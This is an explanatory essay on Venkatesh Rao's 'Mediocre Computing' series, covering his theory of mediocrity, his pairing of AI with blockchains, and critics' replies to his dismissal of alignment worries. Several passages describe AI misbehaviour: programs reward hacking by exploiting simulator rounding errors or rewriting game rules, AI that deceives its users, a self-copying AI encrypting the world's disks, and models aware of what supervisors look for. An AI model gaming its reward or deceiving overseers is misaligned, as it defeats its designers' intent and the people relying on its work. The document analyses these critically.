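# Mediocre Computing: Venkatesh Rao's View of AI as Ordinary, Not Godlike

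## Who Venkatesh Rao is and what he means by mediocrity

Mediocre Computing is a series of essays about artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency by the American writer Venkatesh Rao. He began it in December 2022, two days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Rao thinks that beating champions at chess or Go is a poor measure of a computer, and that matching ordinary people at messy, everyday activities such as writing is harder and more useful. He also thinks that most talk of godlike AI is confused. In these essays, "mediocre" is close to the highest praise Rao gives, and he had spent years on a theory of mediocrity before he applied it to chatbots.

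Rao earned a doctorate in aerospace engineering from the University of Michigan in 2003, according to Thinking Digital's conference biography, *Venkatesh Rao*, and then worked at Cornell University and a Xerox research centre. He has been an independent researcher, writer and management consultant since 2011, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Venkatesh Rao*. His blog, Ribbonfarm, ran from July 2007 to November 2024 and reached 1,133 posts, some of them by guests. He has also written a newsletter since 2015, which he renamed Contraptions in October 2024. Since September 2026 he has used AI at every stage of producing it. Rao describes his own theories as wild and speculative, resting on "questionable assumptions, flimsy evidence", and defends them only as entertaining food for thought.

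Rao set out his idea of mediocrity in "Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre" (April 2018). In "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" (May 2021), he proposed thinking of AI as access to a huge store of accumulated experience instead of as superintelligence, the hypothetical AI that would far outdo humans at nearly all mental tasks. In "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" (August 2022), he dismissed special fears of AI as philosophical nonsense, along with much of the worry about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

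He started the Mediocre Computing series only after that. It is about computing that aims to match average people in open, untidy parts of life. The series considers language models and blockchains together, though most people treat them separately. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word, which lets it write and answer questions. A blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, is a ledger that many computers share. Each new block of entries is tied to the one before, which makes tampering difficult.

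Rao added the older essays to the series later. At the end of 2022, it had two new parts and ten older "prequel" essays, according to *State of the Studio 2022* (2022). He wrote the 2018 essay before ChatGPT existed, and it discusses computers that play Go or misbehave in simulations, not cryptocurrency.

### The 2018 essay

Ribbonfarm's *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre* opens with the idea of a race between human and machine intelligence, which Rao thinks is badly framed. He says the way to survive among AIs and robots is to be more mediocre than they are.

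Rao explains what he means by mediocrity with a joke that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made in 1943. In the cafeteria of Bell Labs in New York, Turing announced that he had no interest in a powerful brain. "All I'm after is just a mediocre brain," he said, something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, the laboratory's parent. In *The Dawn of Mediocre Computing*, Rao takes the story from Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography of Turing and calls it the original form of the Turing test. That's a generous reading, because the remark doesn't describe a test. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers, comes from a paper Turing published in 1950.

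Rao thinks mediocrity is an attitude towards performance in general. A mediocre creature or person holds something back from the present contest, and middling results follow as a side effect. He thinks Turing, like nearly everyone, assumed instead that mediocrity is the middle of a scale from bare competence to excellence.

Rao starts from the computer scientist Donald Knuth's maxim that premature optimisation is the root of all evil, and asks under what conditions optimisation would always be premature. He finds them in what the scholar James Carse called an infinite game, which people play in order to keep playing, unlike a finite game such as a chess match, which they play to win. If nobody knows what the next contest will be, a player has reason to hold something back, because whatever is used up in winning this one won't be available for the next. Rao later summarised the idea as "optimization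 resistance and withheld reserves" in the opening part of *Mediocratopia*, a follow-up series on Ribbonfarm.

Evolution is his main example of an infinite game. In the Cretaceous, an excellent dinosaur was a huge predator, and the huge predators died when the asteroid struck. In Rao's telling, the dinosaurs that lived were unimpressive mid-sized gliders, bad at being dinosaurs and also bad at being birds, at a time when being a good bird did not yet mean anything. Their feeble flying was a spare ability that happened to become useful. The palaeontology is imprecise, since birds had already been flying for tens of millions of years by then. His other example is more accurate. The small bones of the mammalian ear evolved from jaw bones, which Rao attributes to the jaw having more bone than it needed, leaving a surplus for natural selection to work on. He says none of this involved foresight.

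Rao distinguishes mediocrity from "satisficing", a term coined by Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early AI. Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. In Rao's view, a satisficer still accepts a known standard and meets it with as little effort as possible. Someone mediocre in his sense is indifferent to the standard and finds out which rules count by carelessly breaking some of them. They adjust if someone complains, and otherwise they have saved the effort of complying.

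Rao, a strict vegetarian, illustrates mediocrity with a restaurant. A good restaurant meets a customer's requirements in good faith, while a mediocre one serves what it can get away with. It will leave out the slice of meat, which a vegetarian is bound to notice, but keep the chicken stock in the soup, which he probably won't. Rao connects this with *chalta hai*, a Hindi phrase he grew up with that means roughly "it will do". Indians often use it to lament the state of their own country, but to Rao it describes a kind of independence, because the person who says it has judged the situation for himself and, where necessary, overruled the official standard.

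The restaurant example also shows a problem that Rao does not dwell on. The cook saves effort, but the vegetarian gets a bad dinner. Holding back may help people last longer and still leave everyone who depends on their work worse off.

### Moravec's wedge and programs that cheat

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that AI researchers had been wrong about which tasks would be hard for computers, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. In the early decades they worked on logic, theorem-proving and chess, which they associated with clever people, and these turned out to be fairly easy for computers, while opening a door or walking down a street turned out to be hard.

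By 2018, Rao thought the paradox needed an update. Deep learning, in which layered networks learn patterns from large amounts of data, had begun to solve the stubborn problems too. In his view, these problems had been more "heavy" than hard, meaning that they needed more computing power. That left two kinds of easy problem, those a programmer can solve by writing the right rules and those that can be solved with more processors and memory. Rao concluded that what remains hard for computers is being mediocre. He called this Moravec's wedge, after the thin end of a wedge, because a mediocre player uses the present game to slip in an advantage for later ones.

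The step about "heavy" problems is shaky. Rao's chief evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and reached a level that looked magical to human players. But Go has a small board and fixed rules, so a program's mastery of it is weak evidence that doors and streets had become easy.

The rest of the argument doesn't need that step, though. Both of Rao's easy kinds have tight boundaries and a clear idea of success, and machines had beaten people at them. He contrasts them with work so open and messy that no such idea exists. A weak chess player is mediocre compared with the masters, which Rao calls soft mediocrity. An account executive or a television producer, he says, can only be mediocre, because nobody agrees on what excellence or error would be. He calls this hard mediocrity, and his later work on computing grew mostly out of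 it.

In an awkward passage of the same essay, Rao says that computers can be mediocre after all. He starts from the "Lebowski theorem", a quip by the AI researcher Joscha Bach that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function. The reward function is the score that a learning program is trained to raise, and hacking it means getting the score without doing the job. Rao then draws on real cases collected by the writer Janelle Shane. Some programs found tiny rounding errors in a simulated world, used them to break its law of conservation of energy, and used the free energy to win. Others rewrote the rules of the game from inside, or followed the rules but defeated their purpose. Rao classes all this as slacking off and cutting corners, "everything human sociopaths do in organizations". He wrote that computers had learned to be mediocre but could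 not yet compete at it in the open world.

Peter Le Bek, a reader, objected in the comments that a program will put effort into exploiting a loophole, while a mediocre person who stumbles on one won't. By Rao's account, a mediocre person does whatever comes easily and notices only the rules that get in the way. Le Bek added that a model heavily tuned to a rounding error will perform poorly once somebody fixes the bug.

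This is a strong objection, because the purpose of mediocrity was to adapt when the rules change. A program that exploits a bug for every available point keeps nothing in reserve. Like the tyrannosaur, it is too closely adapted to one environment.

Rao did not answer Le Bek in the comments. The closest he came was in Ribbonfarm's *Mediocratopia* (2021), which mentions neither Le Bek nor AI. There he complains that people confuse mediocrity with "Somebody Else's Optimality". When a company gives terrible service to save money, customers call the service mediocre, but the company is optimising hard for its owners. Rao says such aggressive corner-cutting is plainly not mediocrity, which would leave slack everywhere. By that test, the programs in the 2018 essay were not mediocre either, because they were optimising hard for a score that differed from what their designers wanted.

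Rao could have conceded that reward hacking is ruthless optimisation without much harm to his argument. Computers in 2018 would then not have been mediocre in his sense, which would make his claim that mediocrity is hard for computers more consistent. He would, however, have to give up the comfortable picture of misbehaving software as a slacker.

### The game in which the middle score wins

The doubled word in the essay's title comes from a game. Rao remembered it from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Metamagical Themas* and admitted that he had forgotten the details. In his version three people play a series of rounds, and the middle score takes each round. The overall winner is the player with the middle number of rounds won. These are his figures for six rounds, with the correct result beside the one he gave:

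| Round | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Middle score | Winner in Rao's tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Bob | Bob |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | Alice | Alice |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Alice | Bob |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Charlie | Charlie |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Alice | Charlie |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Charlie | Charlie |

Rao gave Charlie three rounds, Bob two and Alice one, and declared Bob the winner. But he misread rounds 3 and 5. Alice had the middle score in both, so the correct count is three rounds for Alice, two for Charlie and one for Bob, which makes Charlie the overall winner.

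Charlie also wins under the original rules. According to Math with Bad Drawings' *Mediocrity* (2026), each player secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever picks the middle number scores that many points. After a fixed number of rounds, the player with the middle total wins. If we treat Rao's figures as the players' picks, Alice has 14 points, Charlie 9 and Bob 5.

Rao's point holds despite his arithmetic. Alice is the best of the three at landing in the middle, and she loses because of it. Being the best at mediocrity would be a kind of excellence, so a mediocre player has to be mediocre even at being mediocre, which is what "mediocre mediocre" means.

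It's less convincing as a picture of an infinite game. Six rounds and a winner make a finite game, and a sharp player would keep count and aim for second place, which is optimising for an odd target. One could make the same objection to the whole theory. In the comments on Ribbonfarm's *Mediocratopia* (2024), the reader Stefan Lesser suggested that mediocrity is itself a kind of optimisation, one that balances many goals instead of maximising one. Rao replied that he meant something deeper than a weighted sum of goals, and pointed to an earlier part of *Mediocratopia*.

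The argument there uses a landscape of hills and valleys. An optimiser looking for low ground follows the slope down to the bottom of a valley. The gradient there is zero, so the optimiser has no slope to follow and only a random jump will get it out. Rao's mediocre agent stays on the slopes, where there is always a better-than-random next move. His most everyday example comes from graduate school. Whenever he worried that someone would beat him to a result, he wrote down the next problem he would work on if they did.

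Staying on the slopes could itself be called a goal. Rao granted in 2021 that one could describe reserves as "optimizing for indeterminate future needs", but said this stretches the word until it is useless. That seems fair, but "mediocrity" can be stretched too. If nobody can say in advance what the reserves are for, it's hard to tell wise restraint from slackness until a crisis comes.

### Stable environments

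Jay, another commenter on the 2018 essay, raised the more basic objection that mediocrity is a gamble that the environment will change. Where it stays the same, natural selection favours specialists, because the waste in being mediocre outweighs the benefit of adaptability. A reader who signed as Blissex added that specialists wipe out generalists in the short run, even though change wipes out the specialists in the long run. A species with large reserves still has to survive the stable period in competition with rivals that keep none.

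Rao didn't reply to Jay or Blissex. His definition gives him a partial defence, since he recommended mediocrity only where optimisation is always premature, which isn't true of a settled environment. But much then depends on how common settled environments are. In a later interview, Sheffield's *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation*, Rao said that evolution has no best design to find because conditions keep shifting. This assumes the constant change that Jay and Blissex had questioned. He allowed in 2021 that all-out optimising can be rational when the future counts for little, as with a fad that buyers will have forgotten by next season. His view is harder to defend when the future counts for a lot and looks much like the present, and the 2018 essay doesn't estimate how often the rules must change before holding back is the better strategy.

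## The theory of mediocre computing

"The Dawn of Mediocre Computing", the essay that opened the series on 3 December 2022, begins with a joke about David Brooks, an opinion columnist at the *New York Times*. Rao wrote that computers, which could already beat the best people at chess and Go, had now done "something far harder" by matching Brooks at writing. He thought ChatGPT had done to the standard high-school essay what cameras did to photorealistic painting.

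Rao was serious about the milestone. He thinks the fair test of a machine that writes is whether anyone can tell its work from a mediocre person's. Beating the best writers is not a workable test, because nobody knows how to hold that contest. The nearest thing to it, the Nobel Prize in Literature, depends on a committee's taste. He rated his own writing at about the same level as Brooks's, and said that for once he saw no reason to change the standard.

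Rao was more confident than his evidence justified. He ended the essay with four answers from ChatGPT about what blockchains and machine learning have in common, and warned that they contained "a couple of howlers". For example, the first answer describes machine-learning models as decentralised by design, while the second calls them typically centralised, which is much nearer the truth. He thought he could just about publish such text under his own name, but that readers would sense something was off unless he tidied it up. ChatGPT had therefore come close to parity by the test he had just proposed, but had not quite reached it.

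Brooks is also an odd choice to represent the average person. Very few people ever get a column in the *New York Times*, and a passable school essay is a much lower standard. Rao can treat the two as one achievement because he doesn't think "better" and "worse" mean much among columnists, but a reader who disagrees will want to know which standard ChatGPT had met.

### Realish domains

Rao gives two definitions that he calls quick and rough. Mediocre computing aims for "parity with mediocre human performance" in realish domains, where excellence has no clear meaning. Excellent computing aims to surpass the best people in closed, stylised domains, where excellence does have a clear meaning.

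Rao uses "realish" to describe settings that people have partly separated from raw nature, such as cities, workplaces, shops and roads. A domain is realish if it is open, structured, gamified and resourced enough for a mediocre performer to survive there, with better odds than in the wilderness. The performer has to meet "illegible" criteria, which people made up but nobody can write out in full.

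Rao's best example is a self-driving taxi. He doesn't take it through the whole definition himself, but it fits each part, and chess makes a useful contrast:

| Part of the definition | Self-driving taxi | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently open | A child can run into the road | No unknown piece can enter the board |
| Sufficiently structured | Traffic laws exist, but they don't cover everything and drivers break them | The rules cover every possible move |
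| Sufficiently gamified | Taxi firms compete for fares, but there is more to a street than that contest | The contest is all there is |
| Sufficiently resourced | Roads, signs, charging points and repair shops are already there | The board supplies nothing to live on |
| Artificial but illegible criteria | Passengers want a good ride, which nobody can fully specify | Checkmate |
| Mediocrity is enough to survive | Ordinary driving could earn enough to pay for power and repairs | A player must win championships to live on the prizes |

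Rao thinks people often overlook the resources an environment provides. A self-driving car could not assemble a charging station in the wild, let alone repair itself. A typical modern human would do no better at finding water, building a shelter or making a fire. He adds that pet cats and dogs outlive feral ones. He therefore considers a realish domain friendlier than a wilderness but far more demanding than chess.

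The resources make it hard to judge how difficult a realish domain is. If a city repaints its road markings and adds charging points, the taxi is more likely to succeed even though its software hasn't changed. A machine may start to pay for itself because it has become more capable or because people have made its surroundings easier to handle.

Rao sees the opposite oddity in chess, where a player must be exceptional to earn even an ordinary living. That's not quite right, since many middling players make a living by teaching. But teaching chess is itself a realish job, so the exception fits his theory.

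Rao also contrasts chess and Go with war, for which they are metaphors. Chess players have Elo ratings calculated from their wins and losses, while biographers argue over whether generals were geniuses or merely lucky, with no further matches to settle the question. In 2022 Rao thought computing was only beginning to reach mediocrity in war, with realistic video games and drones that people control much as they would a video game.

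### Whether mediocre is harder than excellent

The essay's central claim is that mediocre computing in realish domains belongs to "a whole higher category of hardness" than excellent computing in closed ones. Rao also thinks it is far more useful, and insists that he isn't trying to be cute.

Part of Rao's case is that machines beat the champions at chess and Go before they could write a passable column, much as Moravec's paradox would suggest. But the order in which machines master tasks also depends on what researchers try and what data they have. ChatGPT arrived only six years after a program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, which is a short gap if writing a passable column belongs to a higher category of difficulty.

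The rest of the case is about openness. Rao describes realish domains as full of "human-complete" problems, such as earning a living. The phrase echoes computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so a method for solving it would solve them all. If passable writing were harder than chess in anything like this sense, a machine that could write passably should also be able to play chess. But in its first months, ChatGPT could write a column and still made illegal chess moves. Writing and chess seem to be difficult in different ways, and Rao gives no way of translating one into the other.

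Rao also changes both the domain and the standard when he compares the best human play in a closed game with average human work in an open setting. If the average work is harder, openness must add more difficulty than the lower standard takes away. This may well be true, but "mediocre is harder than excellent" is a misleading way to put it, because mediocre chess is much easier than excellent chess.

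The claim can be tested without defining excellent writing or driving, even if success in a realish domain has no clear measure. By Rao's own standard, a panel of readers could try to tell the machine's columns from a columnist's. His taxi example suggests another test, which is whether fares cover the cost of power and repairs.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) used AI models to score human and AI-written economics papers on their ideas and execution. Only 7 of the AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both, while 76 (8.3%) passed the 25th percentile of human papers and 585 (64.1%) passed the lowest human scores. The AI papers' shortfall was about two and a half times larger on ideas than on execution. Whether AI had reached mediocrity in economics therefore depends mostly on the threshold chosen and on which part of the work is counted.

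Even the human average depends on how it is measured. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solve the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples. These puzzles have right answers, so they are much easier to score than writing or driving. Still, the paper warns that its human average is not an absolute measure. It reflects how workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, typically perform at a given rate of pay. Different pay, more time pressure or a broader group of people might have changed the result.

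*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to turn Moravec's paradox into a score for each task in a job. One part of the score is how much professionals with equal training and experience differ in performance. The reasoning is that a wide spread suggests evolution has not fitted people for the task, which may make it easier to systematise. This would at least let someone predict difficulty before a machine succeeds, which Rao's theory doesn't. But professional writers differ enormously, so the index would presumably rate writing as one of the easier things to automate, which is awkward for Rao because writing is his main example.

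All these methods require somebody to choose a score and a cut-off, which makes an open domain more like a closed one. Rao could reply that the hard part is whatever the score leaves out. That is reasonable, but it would mean that almost no result could disprove his claim. The modest version of his claim, that success at closed games is poor evidence of competence outside them, holds up best under testing.

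### Why AI and cryptocurrency belong together

Rao considers language and money the most important realish domains, because vast numbers of mediocre people make good livings by producing words or moving money. He thinks language models are the right way for software to "eat" language, and blockchains the right way for it to eat money. Together, the two technologies could take over everything from contracts to code.

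Rao wrote that computers could now do part of the work of an average central banker and of an average columnist. He supplied samples for the columnist but nothing comparable for the central banker, and the claim about central bankers is doubtful. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, issues new coins on a schedule that its creator fixed in advance, while a central banker is supposed to respond to events. A fixed schedule eliminates the job rather than doing it about as well as the average person.

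Rao also suspects a deeper link between AI and crypto. He calls them "mathematical evil twins", each somehow incomplete without the other, and compares uniting them to uniting relativity and quantum mechanics. He considers this link separate from products that use both, and from the investor Peter Thiel's line that AI is communist and crypto libertarian. The one hint he gives is that AI can produce convincing fakes, while cryptography can prove that something is authentic. Crypto, in turn, attracts hackers, and machine learning can check its code for weaknesses.

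The hint shows that the two technologies are useful to each other, but not that they share any mathematics. When Rao asked ChatGPT what mathematics they have in common, it listed probability, algorithms, optimisation and linear algebra, which are general enough to apply to weather forecasting too.

To his credit, Rao doesn't claim to have the theory. In *Mediocre Computing*, the index page for the series, he calls the project speculative and the unified theory a future one. He says he does not expect to unify anything himself, being "not even mediocre at computer science stuff", and plans to annoy better minds with wrong answers until they find the right ones. He also has a professional tie to blockchains, one half of the pair, since he told Sheffield that he runs the Summer of Protocols for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains.

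### The later essays

Rao reserves most of each later essay for paying subscribers, but the free openings show where he was taking the theory. *Computing as an Infinite Game* adds robotics and the metaverse, by which Rao means virtual and augmented reality, to AI and crypto. He thinks all four are unbounded in at least one direction. A blockchain keeps a history that has no planned end. Deep learning accepts any input and has an ever-growing memory. In robotics and the metaverse, the computer's surroundings can change arbitrarily as it moves.

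He calls computing that deliberately deals with such limits "infinity-aware", and says that it works to continue the game instead of winning it. This carries over the infinite game from his older essays on Ribbonfarm. It's the neatest connection between his theories of mediocrity and computing, though "unbounded" has several meanings here. A ledger that grows every ten minutes is still very orderly, while a street is open in a more troublesome way because nobody can list what might turn up on it.

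In February 2023, Rao changed his definition. *The Mediocre Computing Trilemma* (2023) describes mediocre computing as systems effective enough to survive indefinitely in realish domains, whereas in his opening essay they only had to match mediocre people. These standards differ, since a blockchain might run for a century without matching anyone at anything, while a chatbot might match a columnist and lose its funding next year. It's also unclear whose survival counts, because a person who writes a mediocre column lives on the income, but OpenAI gets the money when ChatGPT writes one.

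The trilemma is that a system can have only two of three properties: forgivability, unguessability and permissionlessness. Rao bases it on the different ways crypto and AI treat secrets. In crypto, people must lock up their data with a cryptographic key or assume it is public, because polite expectations of privacy don't protect it. AI companies collect whatever is public without asking, and expect to create so much value that people forgive them. Rao concludes that either individuals are strong and groups weak, or the reverse.

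A bank account, for example, has a secret password, and the bank can reset it or reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can open an account without the bank's permission. Opening a Bitcoin wallet requires no permission, and nobody can guess its key, but an owner who loses the key loses the money. An AI company can train on public text without permission and hope for forgiveness, but only because the text isn't secret.

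Read this way, the trilemma summarizes some real trade-offs well, but "pick two" is too strict. For example, some crypto wallets let the owner name friends who can jointly restore a lost account, so the owner gives up a little independence for a little forgiveness.

Rao also says that these constraints come from the lowest levels of the technology, so they will reshape human relations instead of changing to suit what people want. He uses them to explain the legal fights over government access to encrypted messages and over the scraping of data for AI. He has a point about encryption, since no law can make a strong key guessable. But a law requiring AI companies to ask before scraping data would change his premise about AI, even though the mathematics would stay the same.

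In *Courage in Computing* (2023), Rao applies the theory to risk. He begins with a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, that the programming language Ada had no clear way to end a program because its designers meant it for missiles, where the program would end when the missile blew up. He calls a system courageous if its designers accepted that dangerous things would happen. His more ordinary example is the language C, which lets programmers handle a computer's memory directly and make serious mistakes with it. The closer software gets to hardware, he says, the less safe and the less fun it becomes. He sees the same thing in code for the Ethereum blockchain, where transactions are irreversible and involve real money.

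Rao contrasts mediocre computing with two rival philosophies. He says supporters of "aligned computing" want the world to be safer than it can be and the human condition to stay unchanged, which he calls "Luddism rebottled". Supporters of "accelerationist computing", in his view, want the world to be more exciting than it can be, with magical, godlike machines and none of the dull work. He considers both groups wishful and says very little working code follows either philosophy. Mediocre computing accepts some danger and a great deal of boredom, and aims to keep technology able to evolve. Rao estimates that 90% of successfully deployed code follows it.

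That figure was very unlikely to be low. If mediocre computing means software that copes with the real world, nearly all software in successful use qualifies.

Rao's attack on alignment is weaker still. ChatGPT, the program that set off the series, was a product of alignment work. OpenAI had trained it on people's ratings of its answers, a method that alignment researchers developed to make models do what users want. Rao's own missile example also weakens his case. He says engineers over-engineer the boring parts so that a missile doesn't explode on the launch pad, and making sure that a machine does what its makers intend is much the same kind of chore. He discusses courage in machine learning only in the subscribers' part of the essay.

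Rao's liking for dullness also shows in another essay in the series, about Apple's Vision Pro headset. He approves of Apple for using a lot of AI in the device without mentioning it in its marketing. He describes AI as an "uncredited and formless modifier of other technologies". For example, someone takes a photograph in the usual way, and AI makes it look like a professional's.

### How readers received it

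On 16 December 2022, the biologist Deric Bownds posted extracts from Rao's opening essay on his MindBlog. His son had sent him the essay and picked out the passages. Bownds thought the argument worth passing on but complained that the text was too long, the sort of "logorrheic writing" that explains why people write TLDR ("too long, didn't read"). The extracts include the definitions of mediocre and excellent computing, which rely on the terms "realish" and "closed" domains, but leave out the definition of "realish".

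The technology writer John Naughton made the essay his long read of the day in Memex's *Thursday 13 April, 2023* (2023). He called it intriguing and said it took an angle he had never considered. It caught his attention because he had been thinking about the "stupendous blandness" of ChatGPT's answers. Blandness is close to the everyday meaning of "mediocre", but Rao had in mind reserves and indifference to standards. The essay was still among the most popular posts on Rao's newsletter in March 2026.

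Rao restated the view at length on Matthew Sheffield's podcast *Theory of Change*, where he said that mediocrity is itself a sign of potential. An aeroplane goes hundreds of times faster than a runner, but because it does that one thing so well, nobody worries that it could also do philosophy. A machine that fumbles at many things, as people do, might be capable of much more. This is a better argument for taking ChatGPT seriously than the comparison with Brooks, because it depends on the range of things ChatGPT can attempt and not on how well it writes.

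In the same interview he said that anyone who claims AI cannot do something should add "yet", and he compared confident theories of its limits to old proofs that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. If every "cannot" is temporary, the higher category of hardness in his own theory is only a rough guide to what machines will manage later. He also advised people who use AI to be lazy. He doesn't bother with elaborate prompts because he expects better models to make them obsolete within months.

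Academic and technical researchers seem to have made little or no use of the theory, and Rao's idea that engineers should aim for mediocrity has stayed mostly with newsletter readers. The nearest parallel in the research literature is *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025), which argues that language models regress to the mean and so fail at creativity in advertising. It treats mediocrity as a fault in language models, though it takes the word from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who meant a statistical average when he wrote about "regression towards mediocrity" in inherited height.

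## Rao's case against special fears of AI, and the replies

Rao's impatience with "aligned computing" predates ChatGPT. "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" (May 2021) starts from a 2009 Google paper's idea that simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less. Rao concludes that the apparent intelligence of a modern AI system is mostly digested experience, and he suggests calling it "Artificial Time". Training a model takes huge computers, which process more games or text than a person could in many lifetimes. Running the finished model takes much less computing power, often only a phone, so an ordinary person can use that experience.

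Rao's example is Magnus Carlsen, who beat the world chess champion Viswanathan Anand, 21 years his senior, in 2013. Rao thinks Carlsen was really the older player, perhaps 200 years old, because he had grown up playing against chess programs. Rao thought that with a good enough writing assistant, he might write like a 1,046-year-old instead of a 46-year-old. He admits he made up the chess figures for effect.

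This picture gives little reason for fear, because people end up in control of the experience. Describing AI as a thousand years of reading makes it sound like something a person could use rather than the rival that "superintelligence" suggests. Time also isn't a human trait, so imagining a great deal of it doesn't tempt anyone to imagine a scheming mind. Rao grants that his own model may be nonsense too, though of a different kind.

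But the essay also describes machines that work without people. AlphaGo Zero produced its own experience by playing against itself, and Rao expects AI to make decisions in areas where humans have no experience to contribute. He says slowing AI to the speed of human institutions would defeat its purpose. If a program can gain centuries' worth of Go experience in weeks, another might do the same with persuasion or breaking into computers. Someone who fears superintelligence could restate the worry in Rao's vocabulary without weakening it.

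"There is no AI alignment problem," Rao wrote more bluntly a month later in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), a Twitter thread. Some people expect steadily improving AI programs to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Rao compared this to expecting better aeroplanes to lead to a time machine. He attributed the fear of superintelligence to clever people overrating cleverness, and pointed out that many people with record IQs have led unimpressive lives. He may be right about clever people, but that is no evidence about AI, because a person with a record IQ still thinks at human speed and can't make copies of himself.

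### The argument in steps

"Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" is the full version of the case. Rao wanders a good deal in it, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. AI carries normal engineering risks, as bridges, toxic chemicals and nuclear weapons do, and engineers can handle them in the normal ways.
2. Special fears of AI come from hyperanthropomorphism, Rao's word for crediting machines with "super" versions of human traits that we barely understand.
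3. The words for these traits, such as "consciousness", "intentionality" and "general intelligence", are pseudo-traits. They are too ill-defined to reason with unless they refer to something that has experience.
4. A special fear therefore makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI, and its experience is an enhanced version of ours.
5. Progress on a measurable quantity, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, establishes neither condition.
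6. There is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Rao had in mind, because material from the internet doesn't give it a world to experience.
7. An AI with a body might have experience, but the chance of its ever posing a special danger is about the same as the chance of discovering that ghosts are real.

Rao concludes that special fear of AI deserves about as much respect as fear of ghosts or hell.

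A link to Rao's essay went up on 21 August 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, and the replies there were mostly hostile. The most thorough came from a user called ukc10014, who had worked in financial markets for 18 years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher in Boston who trained as a physicist, also criticized the essay but admitted that he had only skimmed it. Someone who recommended the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, complained that LessWrong hadn't really engaged with it. That complaint was fair for some of the commenters, one of whom gave up early because the essay seemed to be about consciousness, but several of the objections are good.

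### Bridges, thermostats and deception

Rao's list of normal risks includes killer drones, AI that misreads X-rays, a faulty software update that disables whole fleets of Teslas, and trading algorithms that lose billions. He also thinks ordinary alignment is easy to understand. A driver aligns the wheels of a car with its steering, and someone who sets a thermostat to 68°F has aligned a very simple intelligence with their wishes.

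ukc10014 replied that these examples have little in common. Bridges mostly fail one at a time. Thermostats are simple, and manufacturers know how to recall a bad one. None of the examples involves software that actively tries to deceive or defeat its users, which is the case that worries safety researchers. Engineers also learn from failures, and a badly aligned AI in use all over the world might do so much damage that nobody gets a second try. ukc10014 thought trading algorithms came closest, since even senior managers often can't see how their firm's trading decisions come about, and a failure in one firm can spread to others, as it did in 2008.

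Another problem with Rao's list is that it includes nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world. So a person could agree with Rao that AI is a normal engineering risk and still think it might kill everyone.

In the comments under Rao's essay, one reader challenged him with the example of an AI no cleverer than a human hacker that copies itself and encrypts most of the world's hard disks. Rao answered that this was well within the history of normal engineering risk management, a natural extension of learning to cope with reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. He added that the two sides were too far apart to debate, like creationists and evolutionists, and proposed waiting to see who was right. He explained that he wrote the essay to mark the limits of his own interest, which is reasonable but a much weaker claim than saying other people's fears are nonsense.

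The reader replied that people survive a meltdown and change how they build reactors, but could not "just" write an incident report after losing nearly all their computers. The reader added that governments know reactors can melt down, but that in 2022 no government recognised a comparable danger from AI.

### The bus timetable

Rao takes the idea of philosophical nonsense from Gilbert Ryle. He compares pseudo-traits to the dragons on old sea maps. A sailor who prepares for dragons may pack a spear that proves useful against sharks, but the spells he casts on it do nothing. Rao doesn't deny that the words refer to something real, and he thinks some philosophers use them well. He objects to informal talk about AI, roughly 90% of which he considers nonsense of this kind.

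Looking more moves ahead is not necessarily a step towards superintelligence. People can think a couple of moves ahead in a game and a program can look 30 moves ahead, but a printed bus timetable sets out 1,000 moves before the pattern repeats, and nobody considers it superintelligent. Rao says that people who fear AI extrapolate a number like this, assume that sentience and other such qualities are rising with it, and then give the imaginary result a name such as "AGI".

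Rao is right that looking further ahead isn't the same as being more intelligent. However, a LessWrong reader pointed out that a timetable can't correct itself when roadworks close a street and make it wrong. A Go program, by contrast, picks a new reply to whatever its opponent does. This difference is much closer to what safety researchers care about, and people can observe it without agreeing on what "intelligence" means.

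Rao also complains of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. He says people apply the word "intention" to thermostats, where it is harmless, and then to inscrutable machine gods.

Academic philosophers have made a similar charge more carefully. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument for existential risk against Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who think it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the prediction of superintelligence refers to general intelligence, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals refers only to instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a goal. One possible repair is to use the instrumental sense throughout, and the argument then doesn't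 involve consciousness.

Safety researchers had already begun to define their terms this way. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) count a system as having goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They define "situational awareness" as the ability to use facts about one's own circumstances, such as what human supervisors are looking for. They say that researchers can test for this ability through behaviour and shouldn't confuse it with awareness in the philosophical sense. A later version reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training.

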